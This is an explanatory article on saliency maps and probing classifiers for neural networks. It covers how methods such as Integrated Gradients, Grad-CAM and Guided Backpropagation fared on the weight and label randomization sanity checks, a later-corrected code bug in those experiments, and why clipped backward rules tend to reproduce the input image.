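# Saliency Maps and Probes That Failed Randomization Checks, and Whether Peer Review Had Signalled Their Faithfulness

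## What saliency methods and probes claim to show

Saliency maps and probes are tools for interpreting neural networks, which underlie most image classifiers and all large language models. A saliency map, also called an attribution map, gives each part of an input (usually each pixel of an image) a score meant to show how much it mattered to the model's output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers inside a model. Journals and conferences published many such tools between 2013 and 2019.

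Some saliency methods and probes later did badly on simple controls. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers and got nearly the same maps from several popular methods. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found that some probes could score well by memorizing words. These results also raise the question of whether passing peer review had been any evidence that a method reflects what a network actually computes.

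### Networks, scores and gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of weights and adds a second set of numbers, the biases. A simple nonlinear function then acts on the result before the next layer takes it up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole network as one nested formula:

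f(x) = Wᵐ φ( … φ(W¹x + b¹) … ) + bᵐ

Here x is the input, each W holds a layer's weights, each b holds its biases, and φ is the nonlinear function. In image networks φ is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The designer chooses the architecture, meaning the number, size and wiring of the layers. The weights and biases start out random and training adjusts them, so those values contain whatever the network has learned from its data.

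An image classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Saliency methods usually explain the logit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) pointed out that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell.

The gradient of a class score with respect to the input has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the score and working back through the layers, multiplying by each layer's rate of change. At a ReLU, that rate is 1 where the incoming number was positive and 0 elsewhere. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, while a saliency method holds the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the pixels.

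The smallest useful example has two pixels, one layer and no ReLU:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Its gradient is (w₁, w₂). Suppose the weights are 2 and 0.5, the first pixel is dark (0.1) and the second is bright (0.8). The score is then 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The gradient is four times as large for the first pixel as for the second, but the second pixel contributes twice as much to the score. Both rankings are valid because "how much a pixel mattered" can mean two things. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel, while the product of weight and brightness measures how much the pixel added to this score.

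### Five ways to score a pixel

Write S(x) for the class score of an image x. The plainest saliency map is the size of the gradient:

M(x) = |∂S/∂x|

Simonyan and colleagues applied this map to deep image classifiers, reasoning from linear models, where a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and that function's weights are the gradient. For color images, they kept the largest value across the color channels. They expected the pixels with high values to mark the object's location, and entered a procedure built on the maps in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. Its error rate was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, although they had not trained their network on object locations. This is decent evidence that the maps tend to highlight objects, but weaker evidence about what the network's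 class score depended on.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's own value:

x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, read the product as an estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. They called it a substantial improvement on the plain gradient, on the strength of a figure comparing example images. (Their paper mainly proposed another method, DeepLIFT.)

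Both maps have trouble where the score levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the climb is over by x = 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, the gradient is 0, and the only input there is gets no credit. Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′, usually an all-black image, to the real one:

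IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral closely enough. For the two-pixel model with a black reference, the method gives 0.2 and 0.4, the same as gradient times input.

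*SmoothGrad* addresses a different complaint, that gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient jumps about between images that look identical to a person, and showed one pixel's gradient doing so. They therefore averaged the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* reports that the maps looked best with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and that averaging more than 50 noisy copies changed them little. On the two-pixel model, SmoothGrad just returns the weights because the gradient is the same everywhere.

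*Grad-CAM* stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Many image networks consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording how strongly its pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer, averaged the gradient of the score over each one to get a weight αₖ, and combined them:

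L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

The final ReLU keeps only regions that count in favor of the class. The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 in the networks used, which software then stretches to the size of the image.

All five methods use the ordinary gradient, whereas Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation change the rule for passing signals backward through a layer.

### What people wanted from the maps

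Developers hoped these methods would help them improve their networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) argued that without knowing how these networks work, improving them comes down to trial and error. The methods sometimes did help. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a chemistry network and noticed that several atoms in a molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbors. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which had not fully combined the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, hoping that specialists could use the maps to decide borderline cases.

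Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to look for bias in a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images of each. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it turned out that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class fixed, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. That the map led to a repair that worked is better evidence for it than its appearance. But this is only one case, and someone who suspected gender bias could have found the imbalance by counting the images.

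### What goes into a probe and what comes out

A saliency map concerns one output for one input. Probes address a more general matter, the information that a layer holds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the procedure. A researcher takes a trained model f, runs sentences through it, and records the representation f_l(x), the list of numbers at layer l. A second classifier g then learns to predict a label z from those numbers alone:

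g: f_l(x) → z

The model f might classify reviews as favorable or not, while the probe g is trained to recover each word's part of speech. The model stays frozen throughout, and the result is a single number, usually the probe's accuracy.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the idea for image networks and found that linear probes did better at deeper layers. They likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Older translation systems had grammar written into them, but newer neural ones learned from raw text, and linguists and language engineers wanted to know how much grammar they had picked up. Tenney and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, gave a probe only the vectors for a few words, such as a verb and one of its arguments, and had it predict the relation between them, which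 normally takes the whole sentence to work out. Success would suggest that the encoder had already stored information from the rest of the sentence in those vectors.

According to Belinkov, some researchers took a probe's high accuracy to show that the representation was of good quality, others that the information was readable or extractable, and a few that they had learned how the model does its job. The last conclusion goes well beyond what accuracy measures, because the probe and the model are trained separately, and a layer can contain a property that the model never uses.

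### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that many papers had conflated. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

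A map's usefulness also does not show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the maps do not reflect how the classifier works. In a study by Selvaraju and colleagues, 54 online workers compared maps from two networks that had made identical, correct predictions, and they tended to pick out the more accurate network. The maps were useful for this, but the result does not establish that they were faithful.

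Saliency maps for a real network can't be checked against a right answer, because there isn't one. People can't supply it, since anyone who already understood the network wouldn't need the map. The question is also underspecified, because, as Wang and colleagues observe, there are as many unknown scores as pixels and only one prediction to constrain them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally if the reference is (0, 0) and gives all of it to x₂ if the reference is (1, 0), and both answers are correct because they describe different comparisons.

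Researchers tried indirect tests. One is to cover parts of the image and see whether the score falls most where the map is brightest. Selvaraju and colleagues did this on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful, which may be right, though 0.254 is still weak agreement. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests because a picture with altered pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop for that reason alone. They could find no empirical test that separated a bad map from a badly behaved model, so they argued from axioms instead.

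Smilkov and colleagues wrote that there was "no ground truth" for scoring maps, and followed earlier papers in judging them by appearance, checking whether the highlights fell on the object and not the background. This criterion can penalize a faithful map. Wang and colleagues cite a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the snow, and a reader checking for visual coherence would mark it down.

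### Where such papers appear and who reviews them

The most prestigious outlets in machine learning are conferences. Authors submit a full paper by a deadline, a few volunteer reviewers score it over some weeks, the authors reply, and a senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. Workshops are smaller meetings, usually attached to a conference, that take shorter or unfinished work after a lighter review. Journals are slower and allow repeated revision. Belinkov, for example, submitted his article in March 2021, revised it by July and had it accepted in September. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post on a public server. Moderators may screen it for subject and form, but nobody reviews its claims.

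One piece of work often passes through several of these venues. Belinkov notes that two early probing studies appeared as a workshop paper and a preprint a year or two before their fuller versions. Reviewers at these venues rarely rerun experiments. They work mostly from the manuscript, which for a saliency paper of this period meant formulas, a few scores and many pictures. Readers still care whether work was peer reviewed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, prints formally published citations in one color and work without peer review in another.

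### The logic of a random baseline

You can test an explanation method without knowing the correct explanation by destroying what the method is supposed to explain, running it again, and comparing the two outputs. If the output does not change, the method was not explaining what was destroyed.

Suppose we replace the two-pixel model's weights, 2 and 0.5, with the random numbers −1 and 1.5. The gradient map changes from (2, 0.5) to (−1, 1.5), as it should, because the model has changed. A fake method that scores each pixel by its brightness gives the map (0.1, 0.8) both before and after the swap. On a photograph of a pale dog against a dark wall, this method would produce a crisp, convincing picture of the dog that contained no information about the network.

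What to randomize depends on the claim. If a saliency map is supposed to show what a network learned, the natural things to randomize are the network's weights or its training labels. For a probe, a researcher can randomize the network being probed or the labels the probe has to predict. Belinkov asks how to interpret a probe that scores 87.8. That score means little alone, because probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights. The informative quantity is how much higher the probe scores on the trained network than on a random one.

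Adebayo and colleagues call tests of this kind sanity checks. The name fits because the tests mainly provide evidence against a method rather than for it. Failing is a serious problem for any method that claims to describe what the network learned, but even a method that generated new random noise for every new set of weights would pass easily.

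## The two randomization tests and their results in 2018

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the *model parameter randomization test*, a researcher replaces some or all of a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the *data randomization test*, the researcher trains a second network of the same design on shuffled labels. In both tests, the researcher then makes saliency maps of the same images for the original network and the randomized one, and checks how much the maps differ.

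### Replacing the weights from the top down

The simplest version of the weight test compares a trained network with one whose weights are all random. Adebayo and colleagues mostly used a more gradual version called *cascading randomization*. The researcher first randomizes the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, and makes a new map. They then randomize the next layer down as well, making a new map each time, until no trained layer is left. Inception v3, a large image classifier, has its layers grouped into blocks, so the researchers randomized it one block at a time, in 17 steps. At each step they reset every filter weight and bias in the block, along with the values that rescale its outputs. They drew the new numbers from a bell curve with its tails cut off, and got the same results when they repeated the experiments with uniformly distributed numbers.

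The first few steps are the most informative. Once the top layer is random, the lower layers still detect the same textures and shapes, but the network combines them arbitrarily, so its class scores are meaningless. If a method's map for "junco" (a small bird) looks the same before and after this step, the map can't reflect how the network gets from textures and shapes to "junco".

By the time the cascading randomization reaches a low layer, every layer above it is already random, so the researcher can't tell how much that one layer matters. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained.

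The researchers ran the weight tests on networks of very different sizes. Inception v3 was trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and its top five predictions included the right class 93.9% of the time. A small convolutional network and a simpler network without convolutions were trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Both were about 99% accurate on digits. The researchers also compared maps for Inception v4, a related network, trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray.

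### Training on shuffled labels

For the data test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that one picture of a 3 might be labeled 7 and another 0. The labels stayed fixed during training, but nothing about an image predicted its label. A large enough network can still learn such labels by memorizing each image. The researchers trained each network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right, though it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

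Unlike in the weight test, the second network here has learned its weights through training, but on images no longer matched to their proper labels. The researchers gave the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its maps matched those of a properly trained network, the maps could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

The data test is the weaker evidence of the two. Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on the small networks, using images of digits and clothing that are mostly black background. One of the conference's reviewers also pointed out, in the published reviews, that the features that help a network classify an image could be the same ones that help it memorize the image, in which case a faithful map might not change much. The reviewer still agreed that one would hope to see a difference.

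### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues used four ways to judge whether a map had changed, and the conclusions about some methods depend on which one the reader trusts.

Two of them are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map from lowest to highest score and measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposite ones. The versions differ in whether they keep the sign of each score, which shows whether the pixel counted for the class or against it. Suppose that randomizing the weights turns a four-pixel map with scores of 4, −3, 2 and −1 into one with scores of −4, −3, 2 and 1. The correlation is 1 if the signs are dropped and −0.2 if they are kept. The unsigned version therefore misses a reversal from evidence for a class to evidence against it, while the signed version can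 fall to zero even when the maps look the same drawn without signs. Both versions treat the image as an unordered list of pixels, so they can score two maps as unrelated when one is just the other shifted by a pixel or two.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes closer to what a person sees. It slides a small window (here 5 × 5 pixels) over both maps and compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. But two maps that are smooth or blank over the same large areas can score high even if they differ in the few places that matter.

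The last measure uses *histograms of gradients*, where "gradient" means a change in brightness across the map, not the gradient of a class score. It divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, tallies the directions of the edges in each cell, and correlates the tallies between maps. It detects shared outlines well but is insensitive to where in a cell an edge lies.

The researchers checked what scores these measures give when there is no similarity. They compared gradient maps with random noise over 50 ImageNet photographs, and all four averages came out within 0.002 of zero. A score of 0.5 is therefore far above what noise would produce. But two maps that both trace the outlines of the same photograph will resemble each other for that reason alone, and the comparison with noise doesn't show how high such a pair would score.

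Before comparing maps, the researchers rescaled each one to run from −1 to 1, so none of the four measures would detect a change if randomization only made every score in a map a thousand times smaller. They set no numerical cutoff for passing or failing, and judged the results by looking at the curves and the pictures together.

### How the methods did

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Their maps changed when the top layers were randomized. When the labels were shuffled, the plain gradient's maps also changed a great deal, as did SmoothGrad's, and Grad-CAM's maps broke up into more scattered patches. However, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed as high as those of the methods that failed, so anyone relying on SSIM alone would have failed it too. These high scores may be an artifact of the measure, because Grad-CAM maps are so coarse that almost any of them is nearly flat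 inside a 5-pixel window.

Guided Backpropagation failed. This method follows the ordinary backward pass except at each ReLU, where it also throws away any signal that is negative on its way back:

ordinary rule: pass the signal back if the unit was active

guided rule: pass the signal back if the unit was active *and* the signal is positive

The resulting maps are unusually crisp, and in 2018 they looked the same however many layers the researchers randomized. For the X-ray network, they printed a map from the trained network beside one from a network with entirely random weights, and described the two as virtually indistinguishable. The shuffled-label results were milder. Guided Backpropagation's maps did change visibly, but they still put positive scores on most of the digit, and a reader who saw only the map from the badly trained network would have had little reason to doubt it. (The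 cause of the failure lies in the guided rule itself, which largely cuts the map off from what the later layers compute.)

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel, failed in the same way.

The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depended on the metric. On Inception v3, the shape of the bird was still visible in their maps after the researchers had randomized several blocks, and unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the similarity of the histograms of gradients all stayed fairly high. But signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. So the sizes of the scores stayed roughly the same, while their signs became unrelated to the original ones. With shuffled labels, the signs also changed and the digit remained easy to see. The shapes persist because the image is a factor in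 both formulas.

| Method | Top layers made random | 2018 verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, though SSIM stays high | Pass |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs scrambled, outline of the object remains | Split |
| Guided Backpropagation | No visible change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No visible change | Fail |

How serious a split result is depends on how the reader uses the map. Someone who feeds signed scores into a further calculation would notice that the network had changed, but someone who looks at an unsigned heat map, as most people do, might well miss it. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could conceivably mistake a map from the network trained on random labels for a legitimate one, and their pictures of digits make this hard to dispute.

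All these verdicts also depend on the networks and images tested. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounded the results, and that the experiments do not fully establish the conclusions.

### A convincing map made without a network

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, and it uses no training and no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and a terrier, and compared the results with saliency maps of the same photographs. Several of the saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the edge maps. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also reacted least to randomization.

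Like the fake method that scores pixels by brightness, the edge detector would get a perfect similarity score at every step of the cascade. Yet its picture of the terrier looks like a reasonable explanation for a network's prediction of "terrier", because the dog has more edges than the lawn behind it. Adebayo and colleagues warned of confirmation bias here, where people see the dog outlined, know that the answer was "terrier", and conclude that the network relied on the dog.

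Two of the reviewers doubted that the maps' resemblance to edges proved much, because networks do process edges and a faithful map could well be full of them. One reviewer wanted the similarity measured rather than shown. The reviewers' doubt seems right about the resemblance alone. But Guided Backpropagation's maps also stayed the same when the upper layers were random, and the two findings together count against it.

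Why would a method that uses the network's gradient end up drawing edges? Adebayo and colleagues worked through the smallest convolutional network that does it. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grayscale image, applies a ReLU, and adds up all the results to get a single output:

ℓ(x) = Σ ReLU(w ∗ x)

Here w holds the nine filter weights and w ∗ x is the filter's response at each position. The gradient for a given pixel is a sum over the nine filter positions that cover it:

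∂ℓ/∂(pixel) = Σ a · w

In each term, w is the weight the filter applies to the pixel from that position, and a is 1 if the response there was positive and 0 otherwise. The pixel's brightness does not appear in the formula, so it affects the result only through the nearby values of a.

A single row of pixels is enough to see what follows. Let the brightness be 0.2 for four pixels and then 0.8 for four more, with the same values continuing beyond both ends. Suppose a random filter multiplies the left neighbor by −2, the pixel itself by 1 and the right neighbor by 0.5, and adds the three. In a flat stretch the sum is negative (−0.1 in the dark part, −0.4 in the bright part) and the ReLU switches it off. Only at the two pixels on either side of the boundary is the response positive, at 0.2 and 0.8. Working out the gradient for the eight pixels gives

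0, 0, −2, −1, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0

which is a mark at the edge and nothing anywhere else. Replacing the filter with another random one, say with weights of 1, −3 and 1.5, gives

0, 0, 1, −3, 1.5, 0, 0, 0

The two maps contain different numbers, which a signed comparison would detect, but a person would see the same edge in both, even though neither filter had learned anything. The edge appears because a filter responds uniformly across a flat region and differently at a boundary, whatever its weights are.

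This explains how the architecture alone can put a picture of the object into a map. It is less certain how far the explanation applies to deep networks, and Adebayo and colleagues wrote only that a similar principle may "perhaps" apply to stacked layers. One reviewer called the analysis hand-wavy. Another objected, more convincingly, that a one-layer convolutional network is more or less an edge detector, so a map full of edges may describe it accurately. The plain gradient also produces edges in this toy network but passed the tests on Inception v3, so edges in a tiny model's map don't show how a method will do on a large model.

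Adebayo and colleagues thought the architecture had some relevance. Earlier work had found that networks with random weights can be surprisingly useful for tasks such as removing noise from a picture. A map that depends only on the architecture could therefore be informative, but only for purposes where knowing the architecture is enough. It would not help anyone find out what went wrong in training.

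### The bug in the Guided Backpropagation experiments

A programming error partly produced the paper's most quoted result, that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed "no change" across all architectures and datasets no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation's maps do change once the randomization reaches the lower layers.

Before publication, the first reviewer of the submission by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the manuscript misdescribed Guided Backpropagation, and asked whether the implementation was correct. The reviewer also noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps printed next to them. In one example the Grad-CAM map was zero in the top left corner, so multiplying by it should have made that corner of the Guided Grad-CAM map zero too, but it wasn't. The reviewer gave the paper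 a 7 but would not have argued strongly against rejecting it unless these flaws were fixed. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a spotlight, a distinction that only some accepted papers receive. The published version describes the guided rule correctly, so Adebayo and colleagues seem to have acted on the comment about wording, but the fault in the code was not fixed.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) reran the cascade with different software and got Guided Backpropagation maps that differed from those in the 2018 paper. They reported in a footnote that they had confirmed a bug in the original implementation, which had kept the maps of both Guided methods identical when the randomization reached the early layers.

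Their own results were nevertheless bad for Guided Backpropagation. They used 200 ImageNet images and two other networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and measured similarity with SSIM. When they randomized VGG-16's last layer, the Guided Backpropagation maps did not change. The scores stayed close to 1 even after they began randomizing the convolutional layers too. Several related methods that the 2018 paper had not reported as failing behaved the same way. These experiments are better evidence against Guided Backpropagation than the original ones because they did not share the faulty code.

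In November 2020 the original authors posted a new version of the preprint with the Guided Backpropagation experiments redone, and said that the conclusions were the same. They also added an erratum to the page for their code, *sanity checks saliency*. It withdrew the claim that Guided Backpropagation is completely invariant to randomized weights, but kept the claim that it is invariant to the weights of the higher layers. Randomizing the lower layers too distorts the map, but according to the erratum the map from a fully random network still looks very much like the input image.

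The claim that survived is enough to fail Guided Backpropagation, because the higher layers turn textures and parts of objects into a decision between classes. As Sixt and colleagues put it, a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully. A doctor or engineer who uses Guided Backpropagation to find out why a network chose one class over another sees a picture that would be much the same if the network chose at random.

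However, the correction affects more than the statement that the findings are unchanged suggests. Adebayo and colleagues wrote in their abstract that some methods are independent of the model. That is now too strong for Guided Backpropagation, because the lower layers' weights do affect its maps. The X-ray comparison also implies complete invariance, since every weight in the second network was random, and it needs a rerun before anyone relies on it. So does the finding that Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change when any single layer is randomized, at least for the lower layers.

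Guided Grad-CAM is the least clear case. Grad-CAM's maps change as soon as the top layer is randomized, so a Guided Grad-CAM map, if properly multiplied by one of them, must change too, at least in which regions are bright and which are dark. The fine lines inside those regions come from Guided Backpropagation and would presumably stay the same. Guided Grad-CAM would then be a partial failure, because its coarse outline depends on the whole network but its details mostly don't.

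*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the 2018 paper and appeared in the same month as the correction, made a more careful claim. It repeated the top-down cascade on VGG-16 and concluded only that Guided Backpropagation and several similar methods are invariant to the parameters of the *higher* layers. It also reported a study in which 54 participants had to decide whether a product was fit to sell. As part of the study, they saw the predictions of a dog-breed classifier whose top layer was random, along with maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Participants firmly rejected this classifier because it got the breeds wrong, and rarely mentioned anything amiss in the maps. So a method's maps can change measurably when the weights are random without helping people notice that something has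 happened to the network.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, still makes a claim close to the stronger one that the 2018 paper reported and the erratum withdrew. It describes Guided Backpropagation's maps as similar "all the way" down the cascade, even after the whole model has been changed.

The weight test has become standard for new methods. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call it highly recognized among explainable-AI researchers. Its users sometimes conclude more than it can establish. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascade to a new image classifier with built-in maps, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomization, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The low similarity is evidence that the maps depend on the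 weights, but maps that depend on the weights can still highlight the wrong regions.

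## Why some backward rules ignore the later layers

Guided Backpropagation belongs to a family of saliency methods called *modified backpropagation*. These methods replace the gradient's backward rule with one that usually treats negative numbers differently. Sixt and colleagues tested eight such methods, and only DeepLIFT clearly passed. Six gave maps that barely depended on the later layers, and the result for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) depended on its settings.

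### Clipping negative signals

Zeiler and Fergus introduced an early member of the family, DeconvNet, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to see which pattern in an image had excited a particular unit. Their network contained max-pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by keeping only the largest number in each small window. DeconvNet sets every other unit in the chosen layer to zero and then repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels:

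1. It puts each number back at the position in its window where the largest value had been, using positions saved during the forward pass.
2. It sets negative numbers to zero.
3. It applies the layer's filters in reverse.

Zeiler and Fergus clipped the negative values in their reconstructions of feature maps because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, and they thought a valid reconstruction should not be negative either.

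In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling, so DeconvNet had no saved pooling positions to use. DeconvNet failed to produce a recognizable image for the higher layers. They therefore combined its clipping with the ordinary gradient's rule to create Guided Backpropagation. The table shows what each method passes down through a single ReLU.

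| Number entering the ReLU (forward) | Signal arriving from above (backward) | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient in the second row, where the unit was active and counted against the class. The method sets that negative signal to zero. Springenberg and colleagues did this deliberately, to block signals from neurons that lower the activity they wanted to visualize. They acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient, and their evidence for the method was that it produced sharper pictures.

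RectGrad, a later related method, is stricter. It multiplies each unit's activity by the signal arriving from the layer above and keeps the signal only where the product exceeds a threshold. Sixt and colleagues used the recommended setting, which discards 98% of the signals.

### Why clipping brings back the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argued that DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation partly reconstruct the input image, whatever the network decides about it. A patch of two pixels is enough to show why. Let the first pixel be bright and the second dark, so that the patch is (1, 0), and suppose three filters respond to it:

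(1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7)

The ReLU has switched off any filters that point the other way. Suppose the next layer connects the three remaining filters to "cat" with weights of 1, −2 and 1, and to "dog" with weights of −2, 1 and 0.5. The gradient for each class is the sum of the filters, each multiplied by its weight for that class. Guided Backpropagation computes the same sum after setting the negative weights to zero.

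| | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.3, −2.1) | (−0.95, 0.35) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1.7, −0.7) | (1.05, 0.35) |

The gradient maps disagree about both pixels, but the guided maps both score the bright pixel highest. This is not a coincidence of the numbers chosen, because every filter left in the sum responded to the patch and so points at least partly in the patch's direction. Only a negative weight could reverse that direction, and the method has removed the negative weights.

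With a large number of random filters the match becomes very close. The filters that respond to a patch y are spread evenly around it, so their sideways parts cancel and their average points along y itself. In the gradient, the positive and negative weights from the layer above cancel too, and only noise remains. Clipped weights are never negative, so they can't cancel. Nie and colleagues proved that in a network with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and random Gaussian weights, the guided map for any class k is approximately the image:

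sₖ(x) ≈ x

The result needs many filters, and the proof assumes that all patches have about the same overall brightness. (They thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in the proof.)

The number of filters needed depends on their size. For filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colors, about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A layer without local filters, where every unit connects to every pixel, needs far more. Nie and colleagues ran Guided Backpropagation on a random convolutional network with 256 filters and could make out the cat in the photograph, but a random network with 4,096 fully connected units produced noise. Even 70,000 such units, on a smaller version of the image, did worse than 64 convolutional filters. So these maps are crisp partly because the network's designer chose small filters.

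DeconvNet has no forward mask, so in this simple network it also produces noise. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, the cat appeared in DeconvNet's output. Max-pooling saves the position of the largest value in each window, which usually belongs to an active unit. DeconvNet uses these positions to send the signal back mostly through active units, so it behaves much like Guided Backpropagation.

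The recovery is only partial in a trained network because the filters are not spread evenly. The first layer mostly detects edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. To explain why the maps still ignore the class, Nie and colleagues argued that all units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 send back nearly the same picture. This is the weakest step in the theory, because they inferred it from two units whose weight histograms looked alike, and units with the same distribution of weights can be connected to quite different inputs.

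The experiments support the conclusion better than the histograms do. Nie and colleagues made maps of 10,000 ImageNet photographs for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between each pair of maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for DeconvNet or Guided Backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two hardly changed. When they kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and gave the fully connected layers random weights, the Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same as before. Randomizing just the first convolutional layer made it blurry. This agrees with the corrected version of the 2018 result, in which only the lower layers matter.

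### Passing on only positive contributions

Other backward rules are versions of LRP, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015. LRP treats the class score as a fixed quantity of "relevance". It divides each neuron's share among the neurons below, keeping the total the same at every layer. The versions differ in how they divide each share.

The simplest version to analyze is the *z⁺ rule*, which gives relevance only to the inputs that pushed the neuron up:

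Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺ ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, xᵢ is the activity of neuron i in the lower layer, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight between them if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 12 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −1 to its activity. The z⁺ rule assigns those inputs relevances of 9, 3 and 0.

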